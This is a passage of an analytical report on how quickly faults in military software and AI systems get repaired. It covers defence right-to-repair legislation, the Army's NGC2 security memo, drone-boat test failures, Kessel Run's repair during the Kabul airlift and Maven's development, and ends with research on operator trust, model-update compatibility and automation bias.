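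The committee approved the Senate language by 27 votes to 0, and the House passed a defence bill containing the Goodlander-Harrigan section, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Keep Right-to-Repair in the NDAA* (2026). The group published this letter on 19 November 2026 because it feared that negotiators would again weaken or remove the provisions in the final bill. The fear had some basis, since Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, had been sympathetic to the industry's objections, and the White House had not fully endorsed either text by July.

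### The contractors' objections

The main objection is that companies should keep the intellectual property they create with their own money, especially as many of the products also have civilian uses. *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, makes this argument and calls the fiscal 2026 proposal "a solution in search of a problem". GAO's findings make it hard to accept that there is no problem, at least in the five programmes it studied. The argument about private investment is stronger, because a company that spent $50 million on a sensor could lose much of the sensor's value if the government handed the design to a cheaper manufacturer.

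Aerospace America's *Protecting Innovation While Enabling Readiness* warns that companies, including newcomers to defence, might stop offering the Pentagon their best technology. Officials made a milder claim to GAO, saying that excessive demands for data can make contractors refuse to bid. In the Stryker competition, however, bidders gave up rights in order to win. A company's response probably depends on how much it needs the military's business. An AI company with millions of civilian customers can decline to bid far more easily than a firm that earns nearly all its revenue from the Pentagon.

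*Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reports that some intellectual property scholars disagree with the companies and think the bills would protect patents and trade secrets. The two sides may also be able to compromise on how broadly each makes its claims. Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade*, which opposes the House measure, quotes the legal scholar Elizabeth Rowe, who thinks that the habit of making the widest possible intellectual property claims is bad for companies and the Pentagon alike.

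If a Marine prints a part and it breaks, the manufacturer will not want to pay for the damage, and may not even know that somebody changed its product. The Project On Government Oversight complains that manufacturers threaten to void warranties when troops do their own repairs, but a manufacturer has a fair point if the repair could have caused the failure. This objection is stronger for a trained model than for an antenna mast, because a bad repair to a mast is easy to see, while retraining can do harm that nobody notices. Anyone with the right to change a model would therefore also need the original tests and a record of which version was running when something went wrong.

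### How much of this would reach AI

The bills mention software as well as drawings and manuals, so they could cover military AI. They might still have little effect on a system such as Maven, because an existing commercial licence could fall outside both the Senate and House provisions. The Senate wording that Defense Daily quotes applies to contracts "for the acquisition of noncommercial products", and the Pentagon buys Maven licences as commercial software. According to the Lexington Institute, the House default would apply to future contracts.

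It is also unclear what a right to "software" would include. The Pentagon's purchasing rulebook defines computer software as programs, source code, algorithms and similar material, and excludes databases. This definition was not written with trained models in mind. The most important part of such a model is its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Lawyers could argue over whether the weights, or the images used in training, are more like a program or a database.

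A complete copy of an AI model would help a government repair team less than a drawing of a broken part helps a mechanic, because the model's weights contain no faulty line to find. The team would also need the training data, suitable computers and people who know how the company trained the model. Access to the source code would be much more useful for repairing the ordinary software around the model, such as the map display or the code that merges reports. It would also make faults harder to conceal. Duties on AI suppliers to report faults are a matter for separate proposals.

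### The Army's memo on a battlefield network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's project to replace many separate battlefield programs with a shared network of data and applications. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype for one division, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. On 5 September the Army's chief technology officer, who was also responsible for authorising the system, warned in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk".

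Reuters reported the details in October. The official wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of their actions. Companies had also added applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

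An official may be unable to verify software because a licence forbids it or because nobody has run the checks yet. The count of flaws suggests that the Army could scan at least some of the applications, so the problem was probably not only a dispute over data rights. The missing log is more worrying for fault repair, because if an operator acts on a wrong report, engineers need to know what was on the screen and what the operator did next. US Patriot commanders left a similar gap in 1991 by not using recorders.

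Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Both statements and the memo could be true. The applications whose flaws were counted came from third parties, and a secure platform can still give the wrong people access if somebody sets up its permissions badly. The responses also show a problem with using several suppliers, since each company can defend its own product while the Army has to answer for the combined system.

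The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for sorting and mitigating cybersecurity problems. Army officials said in early October that they had already mitigated the serious deficiencies. If so, they did it within about a month of the memo's date, a very good result compared with the years that sailors waited for physical throttles. However, the Army was assessing its own programme, and it could have mitigated the risk without repairing the code, by removing a faulty application or restricting its users.

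The timing also counts in the companies' favour. The prototype was less than two months into its contract when the official wrote the memo, and early versions are expected to have problems. Under waterfall development, a similar inspection might have come years later, when the permissions would have been much harder to change. The case therefore supports early inspection, whoever employs the programmers. It provides almost no evidence about operator understanding, because the official was concerned with spies and careless users, and a network that passed every security check could still show a commander the wrong location for a friendly unit.

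### Drone boats that stopped, collided or lost contact

Tests of unmanned boats provide more direct evidence of faults in operation, although it comes mostly from journalists relying on leaked documents and unnamed witnesses. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents off California. In the first, a drone boat made by BlackSea suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. A few weeks later, in July, a software problem stalled a drone boat, and while officials were trying to fix it, another drone boat hit its side and jumped over the deck. One of the two boats was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic.

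A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. As in the McCain collision, "human error" could mean carelessness, a confusing display or poor training. The reports do not distinguish between these explanations, and neither accident is evidence of how well a typical operator understood the boats.

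The Wall Street Journal added in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats had shut down in the exercise where BlackSea's boats ran on Anduril's software. Sailors warned afterwards of an "extreme risk to force". Anduril answered that frequent failure is a normal part of developing weapons quickly. This is a reasonable defence for a test, which is meant to find faults before the boats are used in war. But it would be weaker if the same fault caused a second failure, so the important figure is how long it took to get a working fix onto the boats. Anduril has said that it fixed the mismatch, but there is no public date from which to calculate the response time.

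Some of the company's other setbacks had little to do with software or operators. The Journal also described a mechanical problem that damaged an unmanned fighter's engine during a ground test, and a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon after a test of a counter-drone system. Counting all of these as "AI failures" would exaggerate the problems with the AI and hide the ordinary engineering problems.

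The boats also depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which neither their builders nor their operators control. Reuters later reported that a Starlink outage had interrupted a Navy test in August 2025 and left about two dozen boats adrift for almost an hour.

| Test problem | Apparent source | Known time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boat accelerates under tow | Software and human error | None published |
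| Stalled boat and collision | Software and human error | None published |
| More than a dozen boats shut down | Mismatch between two companies' systems | Fixed later, date not public |
| Boats lose contact | Outage of a supplier's network | Almost an hour until service returned |

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that was buying the autonomy software, responded to the accidents by pausing a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers. The pause limited the risk from further tests, but pausing a contract can also take engineers away from the operators who saw the faults.

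A right to repair would not have helped with the Starlink outage, because the Navy could not have restored the service even if it had owned all the code on the boats. It would have needed a second network or boats that could operate without a connection for a while. The U.S. House of Representatives text of December 2026 has a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels. More autonomy could make a lost connection less serious, but operators would then have to predict what a boat will do while they cannot see it or call it back.

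## Observation of systems in use: developers working beside the operators

Kessel Run, a software unit that the US Air Force set up in 2017, writes programs for the centres that plan and direct military flights. Ding's *Machine Failing* presents Kessel Run as a success, in contrast to the Vincennes, the Patriot and the McCain. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, its engineers in Boston repaired an overloaded planning tool in about half a day, while colleagues in Qatar reported what the operators saw.

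### The outage during the Kabul airlift

The tool, SlapShot, shows which aircraft are flying which missions. Planners in Qatar used it to give each flight a precise slot at Kabul's crowded airport. During the evacuation, the number of missions grew tenfold within days, and SlapShot stopped loading. *Making the Kessel Run* (2022), an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine by the unit's then commander, Colonel Brian Beachkofski, describes the repair with unusual precision.

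| Boston time | Event | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 2:49 a.m. | A liaison officer in Qatar reports the fault | 0 |
| 4:03 a.m. | The outage team starts work | 1 h 14 min |
| 7:09 a.m. | SlapShot's developers join and confirm the cause | 4 h 20 min |
| 8:28 a.m. | The applications crash completely | 5 h 39 min |
| 8:40 a.m. | Engineers clear files that had filled the disk | 5 h 51 min |
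| 9:07 a.m. | SlapShot has twice the computing capacity | 6 h 18 min |
| 10:25 a.m. | Developers add a feature that shows missions in smaller groups | 7 h 36 min |
| 4:06 p.m. | Users confirm that the problem is solved | 13 h 17 min |

Beachkofski counts 12 hours from when the product manager woke up, but the operators waited more than 13. The developers did not join for the first third of that wait because it was night in Boston. Having a liaison officer in the room in Qatar did not prevent this delay.

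The fault was also much older than the outage. Kessel Run knew SlapShot could not handle a large surge in missions, but it had put off the work needed to fix this until the following summer. The centre had used the tool for every mission since December 2019, so the full fault response time was probably many months. This resembles one of Ding's routes to an accident, in which a military fields a system with a known hazard. Iterative development did not prevent this, but it made a late repair possible.

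The liaison officers did the job that Müller and colleagues assign to integrators. Coleman, in *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives*, quotes one of them, Josh Pritchett, who explained technical terms to each side and made sure the engineers understood the urgency. He was also a product lead at Kessel Run, so he was better placed to contradict a general than a temporary consultant, who might be afraid to. The engineers tested their changes on a separate copy of the system before releasing them. Loading times fell from between three and six minutes to about three seconds.

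The repair's effect on the evacuation is less clear. Beachkofski writes that Kessel Run helped save more than 123,000 lives. Coleman, who worked in the unit's public affairs office, dates the outage to 23 August, while Beachkofski dates it to the 24th. If Coleman is right, the tool failed on the day the airlift moved a record 21,000 people. Neither account gives the number of flights the outage delayed. Ding adds that a planning error might have sent an aircraft up without refuelling support and forced it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. That would have been serious, but much less so than shooting down an airliner.

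### The programme before Kessel Run

The Air Force had already spent a decade trying to modernise these operations centres. In 2006 it gave Lockheed Martin a $589 million contract for the early work. Lockheed chose not to bid for the main upgrade, AOC 10.2, and Northrop Grumman won the work in 2013. By late 2016 the upgrade was three years late, its estimated development cost had doubled from $374 million to $745 million, and operators had not received any code. The Air Force cancelled it in July 2017.

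Planners at the centre in Qatar were arranging refuelling flights with magnets on a whiteboard. When visitors from the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology, asked the centre's commander about his biggest worry, he said he didn't want them to erase the whiteboard. A team of airmen and employees of Pivotal, a commercial software company, then sat with the planners and built a replacement called Jigsaw in less than four months. *Kessel Run* (Budden, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reports that the job took six people eight hours on the whiteboard, whereas one person could finish it in three with Jigsaw. Better planning also saved the Air Force $750,000 to $1 million a week, mostly in fuel.

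The two projects differed in size as well as method. Jigsaw replaced one whiteboard, while AOC 10.2 was supposed to replace the centre's main systems. That larger job has taken Kessel Run much longer. GovCIO Media's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run’s New Software* describes how the Qatar centre became the first to run its daily operations without the old planning system, after Kessel Run's new suite reached a milestone in 2022. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* reported in February 2026 that the version in service across the Air Force was still 10.1 and that the new suite was only starting to reach other centres.

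### Contractors inside Kessel Run

Kessel Run's staffing was quite different from what Ding's account implies. Ding presents it as the Air Force's own software factory, which suggests that a government team did what contractors had failed to do. *Creating a Cost Estimate for a Software Factory* (Quintal, Marquette and Burke, 2020), a presentation by Kessel Run's own cost staff, divides the factory's software posts as follows.

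| Employer | New development | Integration and sustainment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 68 | 23 | 91 |
| Government civilians | 118 | 17 | 135 |
| Contractors | 302 | 402 | 704 |
| EPASS, a contract for professional support | 40 | 94 | 134 |
| MITRE, a non-profit research organisation | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 564 | 540 | 1,104 |

Government employees held about a fifth of the posts. In integration and sustainment, which includes keeping existing software running, they held only 7 percent. The posts include managers and designers as well as programmers, so the table does not show who wrote the code. The pattern seems to have lasted. Carahsoft's *Kessel Run*, a page from a company that sells technology to governments, cites a 2022 count by the research organisation RAND, in which contractors made up 863 of 1,179 staff.

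A contractor also wrote one of the two applications that Kessel Run became known for during the evacuation. Ding quotes Greg Guillot, the Air Force general in charge, as saying that Kessel Run's software "served as a reliable, adaptable tool". Guillot was talking about C2IMERA, which tracks conditions at air bases, and not about SlapShot. According to Blumenstein, in *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation*, the company Leidos developed C2IMERA's software. The team updated it in four days and added more than 650 user accounts. Guillot separately praised the SlapShot team's speed, so the mix-up does not undermine Ding's view that iterative development worked. But because Leidos developed C2IMERA, Kessel Run is a poor test of in-house development against contractors.

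The method itself came from a company, Pivotal. According to a Department of Defense account, airmen worked in pairs with Pivotal's programmers. In the branch that builds tools for the operations centres, Pivotal supported each product team for 13 months on average.

The government kept control by owning the code and providing product managers, who answered to users for whether the software met their needs. It paid many contractors by the hour, so a new request from Qatar did not mean renegotiating a fixed list of deliverables. In 2018 Air Force leaders also gave Kessel Run a continuous authority to operate, which let it release new versions after automated security checks instead of seeking approval for each one. By 2022 it was releasing code every 3.3 hours on average. A finished change took about eight hours to reach operators, much of it spent burning discs to carry software onto classified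 networks and scanning them on both sides.

Kessel Run is therefore good evidence for close contact, frequent releases and a government that directs the work. Because companies employed most of the people involved, it is weak evidence that government programmers repair faults faster than company programmers.

### Engineers with the 18th Airborne Corps

The Maven Smart System developed in much the same way, except that a company owned the main platform. Probasco found that Colonel O'Callaghan set goals for each 90-day cycle, soldiers complained to the engineers beside them, and companies proposed improvements, sometimes before they had a contract. The programme could also give the same task to two or more vendors and compare the results. At various times it had rival suppliers of computer vision, cloud services and user interfaces. General Michael Kurilla, then the corps' commander, judged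 the project by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets, so developers could abandon a plan that was not working without missing a contractual milestone.

Probasco's team watched company engineers teach soldiers and marines to use the system and note which features were useful or frustrating. Palantir's engineers also accompanied the corps on several deployments abroad. They believed this contact made their changes faster and more effective. Their account of how they worked is credible, but they are not neutral about the results.

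In the most useful episode for fault repair, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and told the developers, who worked with them to improve it across different conditions. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could tell that the model was wrong and knew what to do, which are two of the three parts of operator understanding. Many had at first doubted that AI could help artillery at all, and Probasco calls their later, more selective distrust "justified skepticism". Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, had learned to trust their system without question.

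But Probasco gives no dates for the weather problem, so it is impossible to calculate how long the repair took. The interviews are also bound to miss some errors, because soldiers cannot describe faults they never noticed.

The published measures of Maven's success are mostly about speed. The corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. C4ISRNET reported that by 2024 the corps could complete one step in passing on a target in under a minute. Neither figure shows whether the targets were right. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C".

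Probasco wanted to know what it had taken to build Maven, so her study had no comparison group, such as a similar corps using the same software without engineers on hand. The 18th Airborne is also unusual, because it specialises in rapid deployment and had a commander who championed the project. O'Callaghan understood artillery, AI and government contracting, a combination that Probasco considers crucial. Her observations show that contractors can work closely with operators and how a complaint became a new version of the software, but they cannot show how much of the result came from the engineers' presence rather than from O'Callaghan, the money or the frequent exercises.

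As Maven spreads, the Army could learn more by choosing at random which new units get an engineer immediately and which get one six months later. Trainers could then introduce the same known faults into exercises for both groups and record how long each group took to notice them, report them and receive a correction. They could also test the operators after the engineers had left, because a unit that does well with an engineer present may have learned mainly to ask the engineer.

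### From one corps to 100,000 users

By September 2026, after US forces had used Maven in the war with Iran, it had more than 100,000 users. Judging by Kessel Run's staffing, it would be hard to give them all as much contact with developers as the corps had. In 2020 Kessel Run had more than 8,000 active users and 1,104 software positions, or about one position for every seven users. At that ratio, Maven would need about 14,000 people. The comparison is crude because Kessel Run ran dozens of products and most of its staff did not sit with operators. But even one field engineer for every 200 users would mean 500 engineers, many of whom would need security clearances and have to be willing to deploy.

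The exercises that shaped Maven continue. Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the corps' basement and, according to the Department of War, is now held three times a year for several services, government agencies and companies. In exercise 26-1, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher on to a transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through Maven. Such exercises can expose faults that nobody would find in an office, but they involve only a small fraction of Maven's users, and the units that take part may not be typical of those that received the software later.

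Growth also changes who decides which fault to fix first. When Maven served mainly one corps, O'Callaghan could settle disagreements between users. Now an intelligence analyst may want a display that slows down an artillery officer, and two commands may each consider their own problem the most urgent. An operator whose request is given lower priority has to wait or find a workaround, even if they get on well with the engineers.

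With more users, rare faults will probably also come to light sooner if all reports reach the same team, but each operator will have less influence over repairs. A few important headquarters will probably keep their own engineers, while most users will rely on classes, local experts and a help desk. If so, the corps' experience is a poor guide to how well users without their own engineers understand the system.

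### Ukraine's workshops and foreign suppliers

In Ukraine, manufacturers and operators often work closely because they are in the same country and the war leaves little time for formal reports. Drone pilots send complaints and video straight to manufacturers by phone. Many brigades also run workshops where technicians change radios, antennas and frequencies themselves. They can make a drone usable again without access to the manufacturer's code, which helps when Russian jammers switch to a new frequency. Faults in the flight software or a targeting model are harder to fix this way and usually go back to the developer.

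Units can also replace a bad product instead of waiting for it to be repaired. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Under a government scheme, units earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend them on equipment of their choice through an online market called Brave1. This puts pressure on manufacturers to listen to pilots. However, a manufacturer whose sales fall does not necessarily learn why, and pilots who often switch models have to learn the quirks of each one.

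Foreign suppliers have had more mixed results. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that soldiers in Ukraine's security service had found Anduril's Altius attack drones prone to crashing and missing their targets, and had stopped using them in 2024. In April 2024, the newspaper reported that jamming had defeated drones from the American company Skydio, whose staff then travelled to Ukraine to collect feedback for a new model. Such visits shorten developer distance, but they do not guarantee a quick repair if the product needs a different radio.

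Nearby engineers can do little about some faults. On 24 July 2025, for example, a failure in SpaceX's internal software cut off Starlink service for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. SpaceX restored it faster than Kessel Run had repaired SlapShot. Like the US Navy in its drone-boat test, Ukrainian units could not restore the service themselves.

These cases come mostly from reports by soldiers, officials and companies, all of whom have reasons to praise or criticise particular products. They also leave out many units that had no developer to call. The cases from Ukraine are better evidence that short repair cycles are possible in wartime than of how long a typical repair takes.

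### What close contact costs

An arrangement that depends on personal contact can break down when people leave. O'Callaghan and a few colleagues connected the companies with the soldiers. When Kurilla left to lead the US command for the Middle East, he took his approach to AI with him. That benefited his new command but left the corps dependent on his successor's interest. A field engineer who knows every workaround can be just as hard to replace, especially if nobody has written them down. The Pentagon's inspector general praised the Maven team's management of its contracts in 2022, but recommended that it document its methods better so that others could use them.

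Engineers who deploy with a unit may also be in danger. A civilian who takes a direct part in fighting loses legal protection from attack while doing so, and lawyers could disagree about whether adjusting targeting software near the front counts. A commander cannot order a company's employee to stay as he can a soldier. A plan that relies on an engineer being present may therefore fail when the fighting gets worse and unfamiliar faults are most likely to appear.

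Fast repairs leave less time for testing. Kessel Run reduced this risk by trying changes on a copy of the system, and its automated tests covered more than 85 percent of its code. Such tests can catch programming mistakes but can't determine whether operators will understand a new screen. During the Kabul outage, planners received a new way of dividing up missions in the middle of an operation. They liked it, but a confusing change could have made things worse. The risk is greater with a trained model, since developers who adjust it after hearing from soldiers in the snow might not think to check how the new version performs in bright sunlight.

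Kessel Run lost skills when its government staff left, the same problem that critics of outsourcing often warn of with contractors. Bryon Kroger, one of its founders, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future'* that most Air Force programmers came for only six months, so half the staff turned over twice a year. Even those on three-year postings usually moved on to jobs unrelated to software. The leaders changed every two years. Beachkofski said that training budget cuts had also caused the unit to drift from its original methods by the time he left in 2022. Kroger considered it a failing organisation by then, though he now runs a company that develops military software and may benefit if the government hires more contractors.

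In 2025 Colonel Richard Lopez, appointed to lead Kessel Run in 2022, announced that vendors would do all the coding. The Air Force would hire one vendor for each group of products and pay it for delivering a working capability rather than for hours of labour. Lopez said that the government would still own the code and that its engineers would work with the vendors every day. A senior engineer at the unit, who asked not to be named, called the plan a return to the way the Pentagon had long bought unsuitable software.

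Operators can be involved early even when a contractor writes the code. Hawkins, in *Kessel Run awards OTA for next-gen Aerospace Readiness Enterprise System*, describes an agreement with the company VivSoft for software that manages aircrews. The Air Force signed it only after operators had tested and approved a prototype. A larger test will come with the contract for the next generation of operations centres, which Kessel Run plans to award in June 2027. It wants AI to speed up decisions in those centres.

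Kroger supports having vendors write the code, but thinks the government needs officials who understand software well enough to supervise them. He would still have airmen spend six months building an application beside a company's programmers before moving to the offices that write contracts. The anonymous engineer doubted that the Air Force was ready, because very few people knew how to describe Kessel Run's way of working in a government contract.

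## Experiments on how operators understand automated systems and their updates

An update that corrects a fault can still leave operators worse off for a while, because people who use a system every day learn where it tends to fail, and the new version may fail somewhere else. The published accounts of Kessel Run and Maven mostly measure speed, so they provide little evidence of this effect. Better evidence comes from experiments, although most of them used civilians doing simple tasks.

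### A better model and a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a web game to study AI updates. They paid online workers to label objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

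Marvin's labels were right 80 percent of the time at first. A worker who accepted every label would break even on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0, and so would one who always pressed "compute". The true labels were random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. They could only make money by learning when to trust Marvin, whose errors followed a rule based on visible features. For example, it might mislabel every blue square.

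After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers switched to a version of Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time. Some workers got a version whose errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares, and they did better than before. Others got an equally accurate version that made errors where the old one had been right. They did worse than people who had kept the old Marvin until they learned the new pattern.

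The payments help explain this. A worker who knew Marvin's rule perfectly could earn $2.40 on the last 75 objects with the old version and $2.55 with the new one. Wrongly accepting a single label cost 16 cents, more than the 15-cent improvement. If the penalty for mistakes had been smaller, the more accurate version might have raised workers' earnings immediately.

Military operators often face even higher stakes, but they don't see the result of every decision immediately, as the workers did, and they have no perfect alternative to trusting the AI like the game's "compute" button. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had no such alternative. Operators who seldom find out whether the system was right would probably take much longer to learn a new pattern of errors.

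### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose a military tests two versions of an image classifier on the same 1,000 images.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
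| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The new model is more accurate, and its compatibility score is 740 / 800 = 0.925. But half of its 120 errors are on images where operators had good reason to trust the old model.

An operator who knows exactly which kinds of image the old model gets wrong might check only those 200 images, always correctly. Before the update, no errors get past this operator. Afterwards 60 do, at least until the operator learns the new pattern, and 140 of the checks are no longer necessary. A colleague who accepts every output lets through 120 errors instead of 200. The update therefore harms the operator who understood the system best and helps the one who understood it least, and an average over all users could hide this.

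The score gives a misidentified truck the same weight as a misidentified hospital. It also doesn't account for what a particular operator believed. If the operator had always double-checked the 60 images, the new errors would do no harm. Bansal and colleagues also define a less demanding kind of compatibility, which rules out new errors only on cases where a particular user trusts the AI. But they accept that developers may find it too difficult to track what each user believes, as they would for a system with 100,000 users.

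Ordinary training does not ensure that an updated model is compatible with the earlier one. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was always better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so scores this low may be unusual in practice.

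Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the examples that the old model got right

Here "loss" measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and the developer chooses λ. A higher λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the experiments, raising compatibility somewhat reduced accuracy only a little, but raising it to a very high score could reduce accuracy considerably.

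To calculate the penalty, a developer needs to know which training examples the old model got right. The company that made the old model can easily check this, but a rival that takes over the contract may not be able to run that model. Changing suppliers could therefore disrupt operators more than an ordinary update would. In 2026, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude. Users of any replacement would have had to learn a different model's weaknesses.

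### New versions of language models

The problem has persisted as models have improved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of small language models that anyone can download. They counted "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one did not. In one example, the old version named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version chose the howler monkey.

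The negative flip rate is 1 − *C*. On one set of programming problems, each of the five updates the researchers compared lost at least 8 percent of the old version's correct solutions, a compatibility score of 0.92 or less. The researchers made each model always choose its most probable next word, so chance variation between runs does not explain the flips. But the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase. The best models of late 2026 may lose fewer correct answers.

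Returning to the old version isn't necessarily a good solution. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looked at language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, a task similar to sorting intelligence reports. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. These figures imply that the newer model made about 19 percent more correct judgements. An operator used to the newer model would therefore lose many more correct judgements by going back than an operator used to the older one would lose by upgrading.

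The same paper found that minor updates caused more instability when the models judged documents with a detailed scoring rubric. An update that seems harmless in the model developer's tests might therefore cause problems in a contractor's more complicated product, so the integrator has reason to repeat the comparison on the finished system.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. A model's own confidence was the most useful warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions directly often helped on harder mathematics and programming. They sketched a system that sends risky questions back to the old model. The warning signs they tested require access to a model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access only through an online interface do not provide. A military customer of such a company would have to rely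 on it to run the check.

Users can also misjudge a language model because it does many different jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next. An analyst who sees that a new version writes better summaries might likewise assume it has improved at reading maps.

### Judging whether an update helped

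Operators who ask for a change may be too ready to believe it worked. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 online participants coach a software agent through a small maze of coloured balls and lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system picked a new version that matched their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

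Some participants watched the two versions on the board where they had given their corrections. When an update had made the agent worse overall, only 42.0 percent of this group chose correctly, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Other participants watched the board where the two versions' scores differed most, and 72.7 percent of them chose correctly. Yet the first group gave higher ratings for how well the demonstration showed the effect of their feedback.

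In a comparison group that received every update automatically, 74 percent of updates helped on the board where people had given feedback, but only 65 percent did on average across 18 boards. Soldiers who ask for a model to work better in snow could be misled in the same way if a contractor shows them the new version only on snowy images.

The researchers could find the most revealing board because they knew the correct score for every move. In the field, a developer can find images on which two versions disagree, but someone still has to determine which is right. The experiment also lasted about 25 minutes, and experienced operators might be less easily satisfied.

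### When the advice gets worse

A model can deteriorate unintentionally when an update goes wrong or conditions change. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five earlier studies with 1,074 participants to measure how much of their performance people retained when given bad advice. In a chess study, the researchers had deliberately made the AI's help worse partway through. The share of good moves fell from about 70 percent to 21 percent, then recovered to 33 percent. The study followed players for only ten trials after the change, so they might have recovered further with more time.

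Bad advice also reduced performance in studies of art and dermatology, and the dermatology study involved professional judgement. In the art study, participants who were better at resisting bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good, so simply telling people to distrust the AI would not be a good solution. Operators need to distinguish good advice from bad, which is harder than becoming more sceptical in general.

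### Automation bias and knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment on automation bias with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They gave a first answer, and some then saw a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. Participants could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn compared the first and final answers to see when people gave up their own judgement.

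People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's overconfidence and the description of the adviser's competence also made a difference.

If these results apply to soldiers, a short introductory course could lead someone who distrusts the system to trust it too much. Many of Maven's users are still new to it and may be at about this stage. The results also suggest that whoever introduces a system to its operators has some influence over how they use it. For example, a contractor's instructor who praises the product's test scores may affect how often operators overrule it.

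Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' knowledge of AI but did not assign anyone to learn about it. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education or interest in technology, so the survey cannot show that a given person would follow the curve with more training. The participants were also members of the public, and their errors could not cause a real crash. The experiment is better evidence that people with a little knowledge of AI can misplace their trust than of how much training an operator needs.

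### Showing the system's reasoning and confidence

Showing operators why a system recommends something and how certain it is can help them catch errors. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), volunteers played the operator of several unmanned vehicles. A software agent proposed and ranked two plans for each mission, and it was wrong in three of every eight missions. The researchers compared three displays. The simplest gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included its predictions and uncertainty.

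The volunteers performed better as they received more information. Their response times and workload did not increase, although the researchers noted that earlier studies had found increases in both.

But more information does not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright and colleagues (2016) had volunteers guide a three-vehicle convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Seeing the agent's reasoning made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but adding information they found ambiguous made them more complacent again. RCA's managers had a similar worry about adding an indicator to Aegis.

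Later research suggests that explaining the system is more useful than coaching people about their trust in it. Liu reports that Tatasciore and Loft (2025) found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, whereas feedback on whether they trusted it too much or too little added very little. Liu also cites an experiment by Nair and colleagues (2025) in which people were less easily misled by advice they had requested than by unrequested advice. Maven marks possible targets before the operator can form an opinion. Letting operators look at an image first might reduce automation bias but would take longer.

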